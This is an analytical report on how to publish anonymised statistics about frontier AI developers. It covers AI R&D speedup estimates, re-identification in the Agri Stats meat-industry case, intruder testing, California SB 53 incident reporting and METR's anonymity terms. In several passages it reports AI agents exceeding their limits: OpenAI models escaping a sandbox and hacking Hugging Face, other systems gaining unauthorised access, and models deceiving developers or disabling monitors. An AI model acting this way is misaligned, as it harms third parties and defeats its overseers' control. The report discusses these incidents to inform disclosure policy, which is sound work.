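Another developer might ask its staff how much more they produce with AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

A third developer might count code. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024. Readers of the analysis discussed a simple case in which half of the work is not coding and more coding cannot replace it. In that case, output could at most double even if AI made coding instantaneous. An eightfold increase in code may therefore mean that engineers write more code for each research result, not that they produce results eight times as fast.

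Even with one definition, the answer depends on the method. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. The range for this one company is wider than the range of 1.1 to 2.0 across the five invented developers.

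METR also tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80 percent of the gain, a company progressing twice as fast as before has an AI speedup of about 1.8. For the same rate of progress, one developer might report the total speedup of 2.0 and another the AI speedup of 1.8, a difference as large as the one between A and B.

The companies and their evaluators can also disagree about the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Anthropic's report placed them below it.

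Even if A and B define speedup differently, B can still work out from the four statistics that A reported 2.0, because B's equations use the submitted numbers. But B may not know how fast A's research is really progressing. If A's method could give a result up to 0.3 higher or lower than B's, B can only conclude that A's speedup would be between 1.7 and 2.3 by B's own definition.

The published mean becomes less useful for the same reason. A mean of 1.54 that mixes surveys, code counts and benchmark results does not show how much faster the industry's research has become. The confusion may also affect ordinary readers more than rivals, because a reader who sees only the mean cannot correct for the different definitions. A rival that knows how A measures its speedup, perhaps because A has described the method publicly, can convert A's figure to the rival's own definition.

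## Trying to identify firms in anonymised data before release

A publisher could list each developer's figures without a name instead of adding them together. The publisher can't use the dominance and p% rules to test such a table, because every number in it is one firm's exact figure. Readers may still be able to re-identify the firms. The best-documented example of competitors re-identifying each other comes from the US meat industry, where chicken, pork and turkey companies bought anonymised reports about their rivals from a data company called Agri Stats.

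Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that the US Justice Department filed against Agri Stats in September 2023 and that six states later joined. Agri Stats settled in May 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so the government never had to prove its claims at trial. The Federal Register (2026) reprints the complaint and the proposed settlement. The parts of the complaint that quote company emails or sworn testimony are stronger evidence than the government's own assertions.

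### What Agri Stats collected and how it hid names

Agri Stats, founded in 1985, took data directly from meat processors' accounting systems. When a company joined, a specialist visited to match its ledgers to Agri Stats' categories, which took two to three weeks. For chicken, the data included feed costs and bird weights on farms, wages and line speeds in plants, and the customer, price and quantity for every sale. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) cites an expert's estimate that subscribers accounted for over 95 percent of the chicken processed in the United States from 2007 to 2021.

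Agri Stats checked the data, converted them to common measures and sent them back to the processors in "books" hundreds of pages long. Many of the reports had a separate line for each facility. In a February 2013 book on chicken farming, for example, a table of breeding stock identified each facility only by a line number. But Agri Stats also gave readers a list of the facilities covered, with each one's company and location, so readers only had to match the lines to the facilities.

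The price reports gave averages instead of separate lines, but according to the complaint, some averages covered only two companies, one of which was the reader. The reports also included the reader's own price and volume and the industry's total volume. As an invented example, suppose the reader sold 40 of the 100 pounds at $1.00 and the average price was $1.12. Total sales were $112, and subtracting the reader's $40 leaves $72 for the other company's 60 pounds, or exactly $1.20 a pound. The same subtraction exposes one of two mining companies.

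### How subscribers worked out the names

The government alleges that the lists of participants made companies easier to re-identify, and that at least one subscriber threatened to drop certain reports if Agri Stats removed the lists. The lists also showed when a company joined or left. In 2017 an Agri Stats employee told Smithfield, a pork processor, that its competitor Seaboard would not be in the January report. The government quotes this exchange to show that processors monitored who took part. A reader who knew Seaboard was absent could also have looked for its data among the lines that appeared when it returned.

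A second method was to look for an unusual feature of a facility's operations or products that people in the industry would recognise. The government asserts this in its complaint without giving an example. It quotes a Butterball employee who claimed to be able to identify the companies in a turkey profit report "with 100% certainty", but gives no figures on how often the employee was right.

The most specific evidence is testimony from Tyson's director of competitive intelligence and analysis. After identifying a facility in the profit report, the director could find its data in the other books because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. For instance, if a plant's profit was 3.4172 cents a pound in one table, an unnamed line with 3.4172 in another table almost certainly belonged to the same plant. The match could also reveal the plant's costs and production.

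Some companies made identifying firms a regular task. The government alleges that an employee of the chicken company Mountaire considered it part of her official duties, and that Tyson staff from several departments worked on identifying pork plants, which they called the "naming process". A former Agri Stats employee who had moved to Pilgrim's, another chicken company, told a colleague that the profit book could help identify processors. The complaint also reproduces a December 2015 spreadsheet in which Cargill used Agri Stats reports to track the prices of four named turkey competitors.

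Agri Stats' own staff could reveal information that the reports left out. In 2016 a Cargill employee asked about complaints that Cargill's ground turkey was too expensive. The Agri Stats account manager replied with price comparisons for individual supermarket chains. For one product at Walmart, Cargill charged about 20 cents more than the other main supplier and 11 cents less than a smaller one. The manager didn't name the other suppliers, but anyone who knew which companies supplied Walmart could probably identify them.

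In all, the government accuses nine chicken companies, six turkey companies and several pork companies of re-identifying data. It also alleges that subscribers told Agri Stats about the practice over several years and that the company did nothing to stop it. The complaint is good evidence that competitors will put effort into re-identification, but it doesn't report how many facilities the subscribers named correctly, so other publishers can't get a success rate from it.

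### What Agri Stats answered

Agri Stats denied the allegations. Its lawyer, Justin Bernick, said that its benchmarking services helped keep production costs and consumer prices low, according to Pork Business' *US DOJ Files Meat Industry Antitrust Case Against Agri Stats*. MLex's *Agri Stats files reply for judgment against US DOJ's information-sharing case* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company argued that the government had no evidence of harm to competition in any of the three markets, and that the only purported evidence concerned its sales books.

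These replies address prices and competition but not whether subscribers could identify each other's facilities. The courts have also concentrated on competition. In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to decide the government's case without a trial because factual disputes remained over whether the company's contracts had substantially harmed competition (MLex, 2026).

A court will not necessarily find that an information exchange broke competition law just because it failed to hide its contributors. In *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a private lawsuit over turkey prices, Judge Sunil Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the information exchange claims against five groups of turkey companies, including Butterball and Perdue. Separate price-fixing claims against three of the groups, including Butterball, are to go to trial.

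### The 2026 settlement

Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. Its other reports on US meat processing must meet these conditions:

- Agri Stats may not list the participants, rank them or state how many contributed to a figure.
- It may not publish a single processor's or facility's data, even without a name, except in certain reports on animal feed.
- If a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, every total or average must include at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70 percent of the report's data.
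- In those reports, each quartile average must include at least three facilities.
- The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days must have passed since any production decision they reflect.

The limits of three firms and 70 percent are similar to those in USDA's livestock rule, and they do just as little to prevent the second-largest firm from estimating the largest firm's figures. The quartile condition counts facilities, so three plants belonging to one company would meet it. A publisher of AI data should count owners instead.

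Under the exception for feed reports, Agri Stats may continue to publish some anonymous lines, but it must remove columns such as bird age and weight from many of them, which makes the lines harder to recognise. Each processor can also decide whether its own data appear.

A subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep publishing its less detailed price reports, which anyone can buy. To add a product category, it must normally show that at least five processors made those products in the previous three months and that none had more than 50 percent of US sales. It must also show that three meat buyers asked for the category.

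Judge Tunheim made the terms binding through an interim order on 18 May 2026, while the public could still comment on them. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have entered the final judgment. Two settlements approved in September were separate, private ones. *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (Vickers, 2026) describes one with chicken consumers, and *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims* (MLex) covers one with companies that bought pork directly.

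### The older antitrust safety zone

For many years, US competition authorities had a stricter numerical standard for sharing data among competitors. In their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described surveys of prices and pay that they would not normally challenge. A third party had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to draw on at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 percent of it. The results had to be aggregated enough that recipients could not identify any one provider's prices or pay.

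The guidance was written for health care, but lawyers also used this "safety zone" to advise companies in other industries. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, calling it outdated and too permissive on information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission followed in July.

The three sets of limits differ widely in how well they protect the largest contributor. The table applies them to the invented total of 1,000 units, of which firm A contributes 40 percent and firm B 30 percent. The last column gives the smallest possible error in the second-largest firm's upper estimate of the largest firm's contribution, across all totals that meet the limits.

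| Limits | Minimum number of firms | Maximum share for one firm | Invented total of 1,000 | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old safety zone | 5 | 25% | Fail | 200% |
| New Express Markets categories | 5 | 50% | Pass | Almost none |
| Other Agri Stats totals and averages | 3 | 70% | Pass | Almost none |

Under the old safety zone, the two largest firms could contribute at most half of the total. The other firms therefore contributed at least half, which is at least twice the largest firm's share. Even if the second-largest firm knew the smaller firms' combined figure to within 10 percent, its estimate of the largest firm's figure would still be uncertain by 20 percent or more. Contributions of 50, 47, 1, 1 and 1 meet the Express Markets limits, but the second-largest firm can subtract its 47 from the total of 100 and estimate the largest firm's figure at 53, only 6 percent too high.

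Frontier developers would probably fail the old standard too, because it limits each firm to 25 percent of the total. By Epoch AI's medians for total capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI has 28 percent of the five developers' combined capacity and Google DeepMind has 26 percent.

Passing any of these numerical tests does not make a release lawful. The settlement binds only Agri Stats and those acting with it. The Justice Department's lawyers, explaining the settlement, wrote that even averages and anonymised data can harm competition, and that the risk depends on the case. They were particularly concerned about data that are recent, detailed, reliable and available only to one side of a market. A public report on AI would avoid the last problem, but a publisher should still get legal advice before organising an exchange of data among competitors.

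### Running a trial before release

The methods in the Agri Stats complaint suggest a practical test. Before publishing a table without names, the publisher can ask well-informed people to try to put the names back. Statistical offices call this intruder testing. For a report on AI developers, it could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who know the industry well, such as former laboratory employees, chip analysts and specialist journalists. Have them sign confidentiality agreements, and exclude anyone who currently works for a contributor or one of its suppliers or investors.
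2. Give them the draft exactly as readers would see it, with the same decimal places, order and footnotes. Also give them the list of contributors, earlier reports and enough time to search public sources.
3. With the contributor's permission, give some testers one developer's real figures so that they can act as that developer. If permission is refused, they can use a public estimate instead.
4. Ask every tester to match a name to each line and write down their reasons and confidence before they see the answers.
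5. Compare the answers with the truth, revise the draft, and repeat the test with new people, because the first group now knows too much.

The publisher could also use an AI model as a tester, since it can search many public documents quickly. But sending the draft to a model that runs on a contributor's servers would give that company access to its rivals' data. Running an open-weight model on the publisher's own machines avoids this.

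The publisher can do some of the identification testing itself before recruiting anyone. Suppose it plans to list the five invented speedups (2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1) without names. Someone who assumes that developers with more research compute get larger speedups could rank the developers by public estimates of their compute and match the two lists. If that ranking matches the order of the speedups, they would name all five developers correctly. Shuffling the list would not help, because any reader can sort it again.

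### Comparing the answers with chance

A tester who matches N names to N lines at random will get one right on average, because each name has a 1/N chance of being correct and N × 1/N = 1. This is true whether the data covers five developers or 500 meat plants, so an average of one correct answer per tester is no evidence of re-identification.

With five developers, a random matching of names gets none right 37 percent of the time, one right 38 percent, two right 17 percent, three right 8 percent, and all five right one time in 120. Getting exactly four right is impossible, because if four names are correct, the fifth must be too.

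A contributor already knows which line is its own, so it has fewer lines left to match to firms. The table shows the chance of success by guessing alone.

| Developers | Outsider names a given line | Outsider names every line | Contributor names a given rival's line | Contributor names every rival's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 4% | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 4% |
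| 6 | 17% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.8% |

With three developers, B has an even chance of naming both rivals' lines correctly by guessing. A perfect score from one tester acting as B would therefore prove very little. But because a guess is so likely to be right, removing the names offers little protection, whatever the test finds.

The publisher should look at each line separately as well as at the average. Suppose ten outside testers produce these invented results for developers A to E:

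| Line | Correct answers out of 10 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 7 | 2 |

Nearly every tester recognised A, and most recognised E, which the average of 2.6 correct answers per tester doesn't show. The results for B, C and D are about what testers would get by identifying A and E and guessing the rest, since matching three names at random gets one right on average. The publisher needs to change or remove the lines for A and E, then check whether the others are still hard to tell apart.

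Ten testers who all relied on the same published estimate could be right or wrong together, so their answers may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Their written reasons show whether they shared a source and whether any answer was a guess. If one tester finds an unusual figure from a line of the report in a company's filing, that line is unsafe even if the other nine testers missed the match, because a competitor needs only one analyst to find it.

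The publisher should decide before the trial what result would block publication, just as it should set p in advance under the p% rule. One reasonable standard is to withhold a line if any tester can prove which developer it belongs to, or if at least half of the testers name the developer correctly. The second limit is too low for testers acting as a contributor in a three-developer report, because guessing between the other two developers would be right about half the time.

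### How far the meat evidence applies to AI

The Agri Stats reports gave subscribers much more to work with than an AI report is likely to. They contained thousands of figures about individual facilities, and new reports arrived every week or month. Once subscribers recognised a plant, they could follow it through other tables and later reports. An annual report with one speedup per developer would have no other tables in which to follow a developer, and rivals would have fewer chances to practise identifying firms.

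AI developers would be easier to identify in other ways. The settlement bans lists of participants and counts of contributors to protect meat processors, but neither ban would hide the four companies in METR's assessment. A meat plant's figure might need four decimal places to be unique among many plants, whereas the five invented speedups all differ at one decimal place, so a reader who knew one developer's speedup could find its line immediately.

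Readers may also identify a firm by matching figures in the report to figures published elsewhere. If a table of unnamed developers included a fourfold gain from a staff survey in March 2026, readers who remembered Anthropic's published poll would suspect the figure was Anthropic's. A note that one developer measured its speedup from merged code could be as revealing, just as an unusual product can identify a meat plant.

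The complaint gives much less information about totals that combine several firms, because most of its examples, apart from the averages for two companies, involve separate lines or rankings. The (p,q) rule is a more direct test for such totals, but a trial can help the publisher choose q. Testers would estimate the combined compute of C, D and E from public sources, and the publisher would measure how far off they are.

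A trial provides stronger evidence when testers identify a developer than when they don't. If outsiders can name a developer after a few days, its competitors almost certainly can too, but a competitor might also succeed where outsiders fail, because it has its own data, more time and employees who may have worked for the other developers. The settlement requires Agri Stats to have safeguards for staff who move to or between processors, and to forbid its employees from helping anyone identify contributors. A publisher of AI developers' data needs similar rules for its own staff and testers, who will know which of the testers' guesses were right.

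## Checking incident counts and statements about unnamed companies

The earliest joint reports on frontier developers are likely to contain counts of safety incidents and written findings, not totals of research compute. California's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, and METR published written findings about four named companies in May 2026. Reports like these can reveal which developer's model caused an incident, or how a developer answered a question. The p% rule is little help here because it tests whether someone could estimate a company's figure to within a set percentage, such as 15 percent, and the secret is often a yes or a no.

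### What developers send to California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known by its bill number, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
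- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

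A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES doesn't have to review theirs.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. Cal OES and the Attorney General can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so some officials may know which developer was involved.

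### What the annual report may contain

Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit disclosing. The Act doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", and it sets no minimum number of incidents or developers.

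The Cal OES web page where developers submit reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no method for aggregating them. In August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the due date but no title or document. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out the Act, listed how to triage incident information as one of the design choices facing California.

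The Attorney General must produce a second anonymised report each year on warnings from developers' employees. The employer is the most likely to try to identify people from this report, because it wants to know who complained. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a company that recognises the subject of a warning may have only a few people to suspect. The same event could appear in both reports, so the two offices should compare their drafts before release.

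### When the count is very small

The first count could be zero. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local (2026). At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the Act.

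If the count is zero, every reader learns that Cal OES reviewed no qualifying incident from any developer. If it is one, and the incident came from a developer, that developer learns that Cal OES reviewed none from its rivals, but other readers can't tell from the count whose incident it was.

A larger incident count is not necessarily safer to publish. Suppose Cal OES counts 12 incidents, of which 9 happened at A and 3 at B. B can subtract its own 3 and conclude that A had at most 9, which is the true number. A minimum-count rule for incidents should therefore apply to the number of developers involved, counting those with the same owner as one, rather than to the number of incidents.

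Breaking the count down makes the problem worse. A table of the four kinds of incident by quarter has 16 cells, so five incidents would leave at least 11 of them empty. *Magnitude tabular data* deals with sums of money, but *Frequency tables* explains the danger of a count of 1 surrounded by zeros. Once a reader recognises who is behind the 1, the reader can learn something new about that person or firm from every other column. For example, a newspaper may have reported that a developer's model deceived its monitors in March. If the table has only one deception incident for that quarter, a column on internal use would show whether staff were using the model inside the company.

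AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois, like California, have enacted incident reporting. If those states publish their own counts, a reader could compare them with California's, although an incident that counts in one state may not count in another.

### Matching an incident to a news story

Even if a report hides an incident count, readers may be able to find an incident it describes in the news by using the date, type and severity.

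Under the current definitions, incidents involving model weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control count only if they hurt people or do great damage, so most would probably reach the press or a court. Deception incidents count even if no one is injured, so they could remain known only to the company. The report's anonymity is likely to be most effective for these incidents, since outsiders may have no public record to match them with.

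California may soon require developers to report more of the incidents that are already public. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported. The resulting proposals, which are not law, include expanding incident reporting, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

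Suppose the state adopts a wider definition that covers the Hugging Face hack, and a later report contains this invented entry: "Fewer than five incidents. July 2026. Loss of control during internal testing. Unauthorised access to another company's systems. No injuries." The entry hides the exact count, but the description points to OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face described the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI acknowledged its models' role days later. If the entry also included the figure of roughly 17,000 automated actions, which Hugging Face published, readers could be almost certain that the company was OpenAI.

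A vaguer entry would fit more developers. By September, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. An entry that mentioned only such access, without a date or cause, would fit OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Meta. But adding the cause could identify the company. At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three such cases. In each, someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's models had instead exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service, so a short note on the cause would distinguish it from Anthropic's cases.

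Replacing an incident's date with the date Cal OES received the report would not help much, because developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Giving only the year is safer, and the Act allows this because it doesn't require the annual report to date each incident.

An entry can also reveal something about a model's training compute. The Act's definition of a frontier model requires more than 10²⁶ operations. A reader who recognises the model can infer that it exceeded that level, unless Cal OES also includes incidents from smaller models, which the Act encourages developers to report but doesn't require them to. This would be informative for Anthropic, because most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer operations, as Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

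Before release, Cal OES could search the news for each entry and remove details until the entry fits several developers. It could test whether it had removed enough by asking outsiders to identify the developer.

### How METR handled companies' private information

METR's assessment in February and March 2026 was voluntary, and the companies had more control over the information than they have under SB 53. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR describes what happened to that information:

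1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have any of it redacted or made anonymous.
3. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR made small corrections and additions after they commented on the draft.

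Any company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. Because of this "silent exit" option, readers cannot know whether another company joined and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

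Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about what was missing. METR itself states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the report's evidence combined incidents that companies had described privately with incidents from public documents and METR's own tests. Mixing sources gives some protection, but a reader can check the public documents and set those incidents aside, and the fewer incidents that remain, the weaker the protection.

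### What "one", "all" and "none" reveal

Suppose a report on four named companies states how many of them answered yes to a question, such as whether a model had ever disabled a monitor. The table shows what different readers can conclude. Each percentage is the chance that a particular company answered yes, assuming the reader had no reason to suspect one company more than another.

| Companies that answered yes | Outsider | Company that answered yes | Company that answered no |
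|---|---|---|---|
| None | Knows every answer | – | Knows every answer |
| One | 25% for each company | Knows the others all answered no | 33% for each other company |
| Two | 50% for each company | 33% for each other company | 67% for each other company |
| Three | 75% for each company | 67% for each other company | Knows the others all answered yes |
| All four | Knows every answer | Knows every answer | – |

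A statement that "all" or "none" of the companies did something reveals every company's answer, even if no company can be identified. *Frequency tables* calls this group attribute disclosure and describes it as a much neglected threat. In its example, a table shows that all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a resident is married also knows that the resident works full time.

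METR's progress report, for example, cites as evidence the companies' statement that they "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible". Because METR named the four participants, readers know that each of them said this. This is acceptable if every company agrees to it, as METR's approval process allowed, but the publisher should not treat such a statement as anonymous.

A count of "three of four" reveals less to outsiders, but the one company that answered no can tell that the other three answered yes. The handbook gives a similar example of six divorced people, five of whom work full time. The one who works part time can tell that all the others work full time. If the count is "one company", the company that answered yes likewise learns that the other three answered no.

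With four participants, "two" is the only exact count of yes answers that leaves every company unsure about each rival's answer. But if two companies share their answers and they match, both know that the other two gave the opposite answer. With three participants, no exact count is safe. If only one company answers yes, it learns that the other two answered no, and if two answer yes, the third learns that they did. With five participants, the publisher can safely report "two" or "three" if companies don't share their answers.

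Less exact wording can make companies harder to identify. If the publisher writes that "at least one company" answered yes, a company that did so cannot tell whether others did too. "Most companies" gives less protection. In a group of four it means three or four, and readers will probably assume three because the publisher could otherwise have written "all".

### Clues that improve the odds

When a report on four companies attributes an incident to "one company", a reader guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of naming the right one. That is weak protection, and outside knowledge can weaken it further. If a reader thinks company A is three times as likely as each of the others to have had the incident, the reader's probability that it was A is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50 percent. If the reader is company B and knows it was not responsible, that probability rises to 3/5, or 60 percent.

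A report identifies an unnamed company if it names all the others. If a report on four companies describes the monitoring at A, B and C by name and then says that "one company" has no monitoring at night, readers will know it is D. METR let each company choose anonymity for its own information, which can cause this problem if three companies agree to be named and the fourth does not. For any given topic, the publisher should name all four companies or none of them.

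Readers can also identify an unnamed company by combining several statements about it. Suppose one statement could apply only to A or B, and another only to A or C. If the report calls the company "Company 1" both times, it must be A. Without the shared label, readers can't tell whether the statements are about the same company. Subscribers to Agri Stats used a similar method when they followed a plant's profit figure from one table to another.

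The group can also change between reports. METR has added Amazon to the companies in its pilot risk assessments, according to its website. A fifth participant would lower an outsider's chance of guessing correctly from 25 to 20 percent. But if one report stated that all four companies followed a practice, and the next stated that four out of five did, readers would suspect that Amazon was the exception, although one of the original four might have stopped.

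If one of four companies silently leaves, however, a guess about the other three is more likely to be right, and exact numbers are no longer safe to publish. A publisher that lets companies leave late in the process should therefore recheck every anonymous statement once all the remaining companies have decided to stay.

### Whether the public should know the names

Even when anonymity works, it has drawbacks. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's report may show how far AI models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but will not publicly identify which models pose the threat. A customer choosing between two developers could not use the report to avoid the more dangerous one. A developer with a good record would also come under suspicion because of a rival's incident.

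Supporters of anonymity can reply that companies will report more if they don't expect bad publicity. METR offered its exit and anonymity terms partly to maintain good working relationships with the companies, and all four gave it more direct access to non-public information than it had in earlier assessments. This is some evidence that the supporters are right, but METR had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the companies would have refused stricter terms.

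The argument is weaker in California, where reporting is compulsory and a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The Legislature also gave a different reason for keeping the original reports secret, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But a developer may be the only one who knows that its model deceived it, and must judge whether the deception was serious enough to report. So its willingness to report still matters, as it does for incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

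Anonymity in the annual report doesn't stop the state from acting against a developer, because Cal OES receives the original incident report and can share it with other authorities. The public also gets some named information, because large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, although they may redact trade secrets.

Developers have sometimes disclosed incidents under their own names when the law did not require it. Those disclosures are not a reliable substitute for confidential reporting, because OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face hack only after the victim had made it public. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. KQED noted in July that the lack of similar announcements from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not show that they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed some of its own within weeks.

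## Choosing how to alter or withhold figures

When a figure fails its test, the publisher can leave it out, make it less precise, publish it late or add random error to it. These protections stop different intruders and make the report less useful in different ways. The invented total of 1,000 units illustrates the differences. It failed a 15 percent margin once B knew the combined compute of C, D and E to within 10 percent, because B could then place A between 370 and 430 units. For the total to pass, B's estimate of A's 400 units must be uncertain by at least 60 units in either direction.

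### Suppression

Suppression means leaving a cell blank. A single blank protects very little if the publisher prints the totals that include it. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, an industrial sector produced €56,600 million, split among three subsectors. The agency withholds one subsector's figure and prints the other two, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Any reader can subtract those from the sector total to get the missing figure, €998 million.

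A table with rows and columns gives readers two ways to do this. Suppose the publisher divides the 1,000 units by location and use, and only C carries out training runs abroad:

| | Training runs | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Abroad | (blank) | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Readers can calculate C's blanked figure from the row, as 300 − 250 = 50, or from the column, as 400 − 350 = 50. Blanking the 250 as well prevents the first calculation but not the second. The publisher has to leave at least two blanks in every row and column that has any. In a table this small, that means removing the whole breakdown, all four inner cells, to protect one. Readers then know only that training runs abroad use between 0 and 300 units.

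Suppression removes much of the data from large tables too. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60 percent of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its quarterly census of employment and wages. They also point out that suppression is designed to stop only a weak attacker, who can add and subtract but has no outside data. The states own the data behind the census and can publish their own tables, so a reader may be able to use one agency's tables to fill in figures that another withheld. For the same reason, two governments that collected compute figures from the same developers would have to agree on which cells to leave blank.

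Suppression protects a single industry total well because the report has no other figures from which readers could work it out, but withholding it leaves the report with nothing to publish. If the publisher withholds the total of 750 for A, B and E, readers learn only that it failed the disclosure rule. If B knew that the publisher used a 15% rule, it could also infer that E has less than 15% of A's compute, but this wouldn't give B an upper limit on A's compute.

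The publisher can at least describe what it left out. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. METR shared its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check the conclusions against the redacted evidence, but they knew it existed.

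### Rounding and bands

A publisher can blur the total by rounding it or by giving a band. If it prints "between 900 and 1,100 units", B has to allow for a total of 1,100 and can conclude only that A has at most 800 units, instead of 700. Against an intruder with no outside knowledge, this is a small gain on a total that was already safe. Against better-informed intruders, it makes more difference:

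| Published total | B's ceiling on A with no outside knowledge | B's range for A if it knows C, D and E combined to within 10% | Range for A if the intruder knows all four other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 | 700 | 370–430 | 400 |
| Rounded to the nearest 50 | 725 | 345–455 | 375–425 |
| Rounded to the nearest 100 | 750 | 320–480 | 350–450 |
| Between 900 and 1,100 | 800 | 270–530 | 300–500 |
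| Between 1,000 and 1,200 | 900 | 370–630 | 400–600 |

Rounding to the nearest 100 leaves B's estimate of A uncertain by 20 percent either way, so the total now passes. It also passes if B and C pool their figures and know D and E combined to within 10 percent, because they can only narrow A to between 335 and 465. An intruder who knows all four other figures exactly can still estimate A to within 12.5 percent, which is too close. To prevent that, the publisher would need to use the band from 900 to 1,100.

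The last row shows the weakness of bands. The range is as wide as in the row above, but the true total lies at the band's lower edge, so B's lower limit for A is 370, the same as with the exact total. Rounding to the nearest 100 worked partly because the true total, 1,000, is a round number. If A had 440 units and the total were 1,040, the publisher would still print 1,000 and B's range for A would still be 320 to 480, but the upper limit would be only 9 percent above A's true figure.

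The publisher should fix the band's edges before it sees any data, test the result, and withhold the total if the result fails the test. If it instead centered the band on the true total, readers who knew this could recover the exact total by taking the midpoint.

This kind of rounding makes a single total only slightly less accurate. A total rounded to the nearest 100 is off by at most 5 percent, which is about 13 days' growth for a developer whose capacity quadruples every year. The error matters more when readers compare two years. If the printed total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, the true increase could be anything from 100 to 300.

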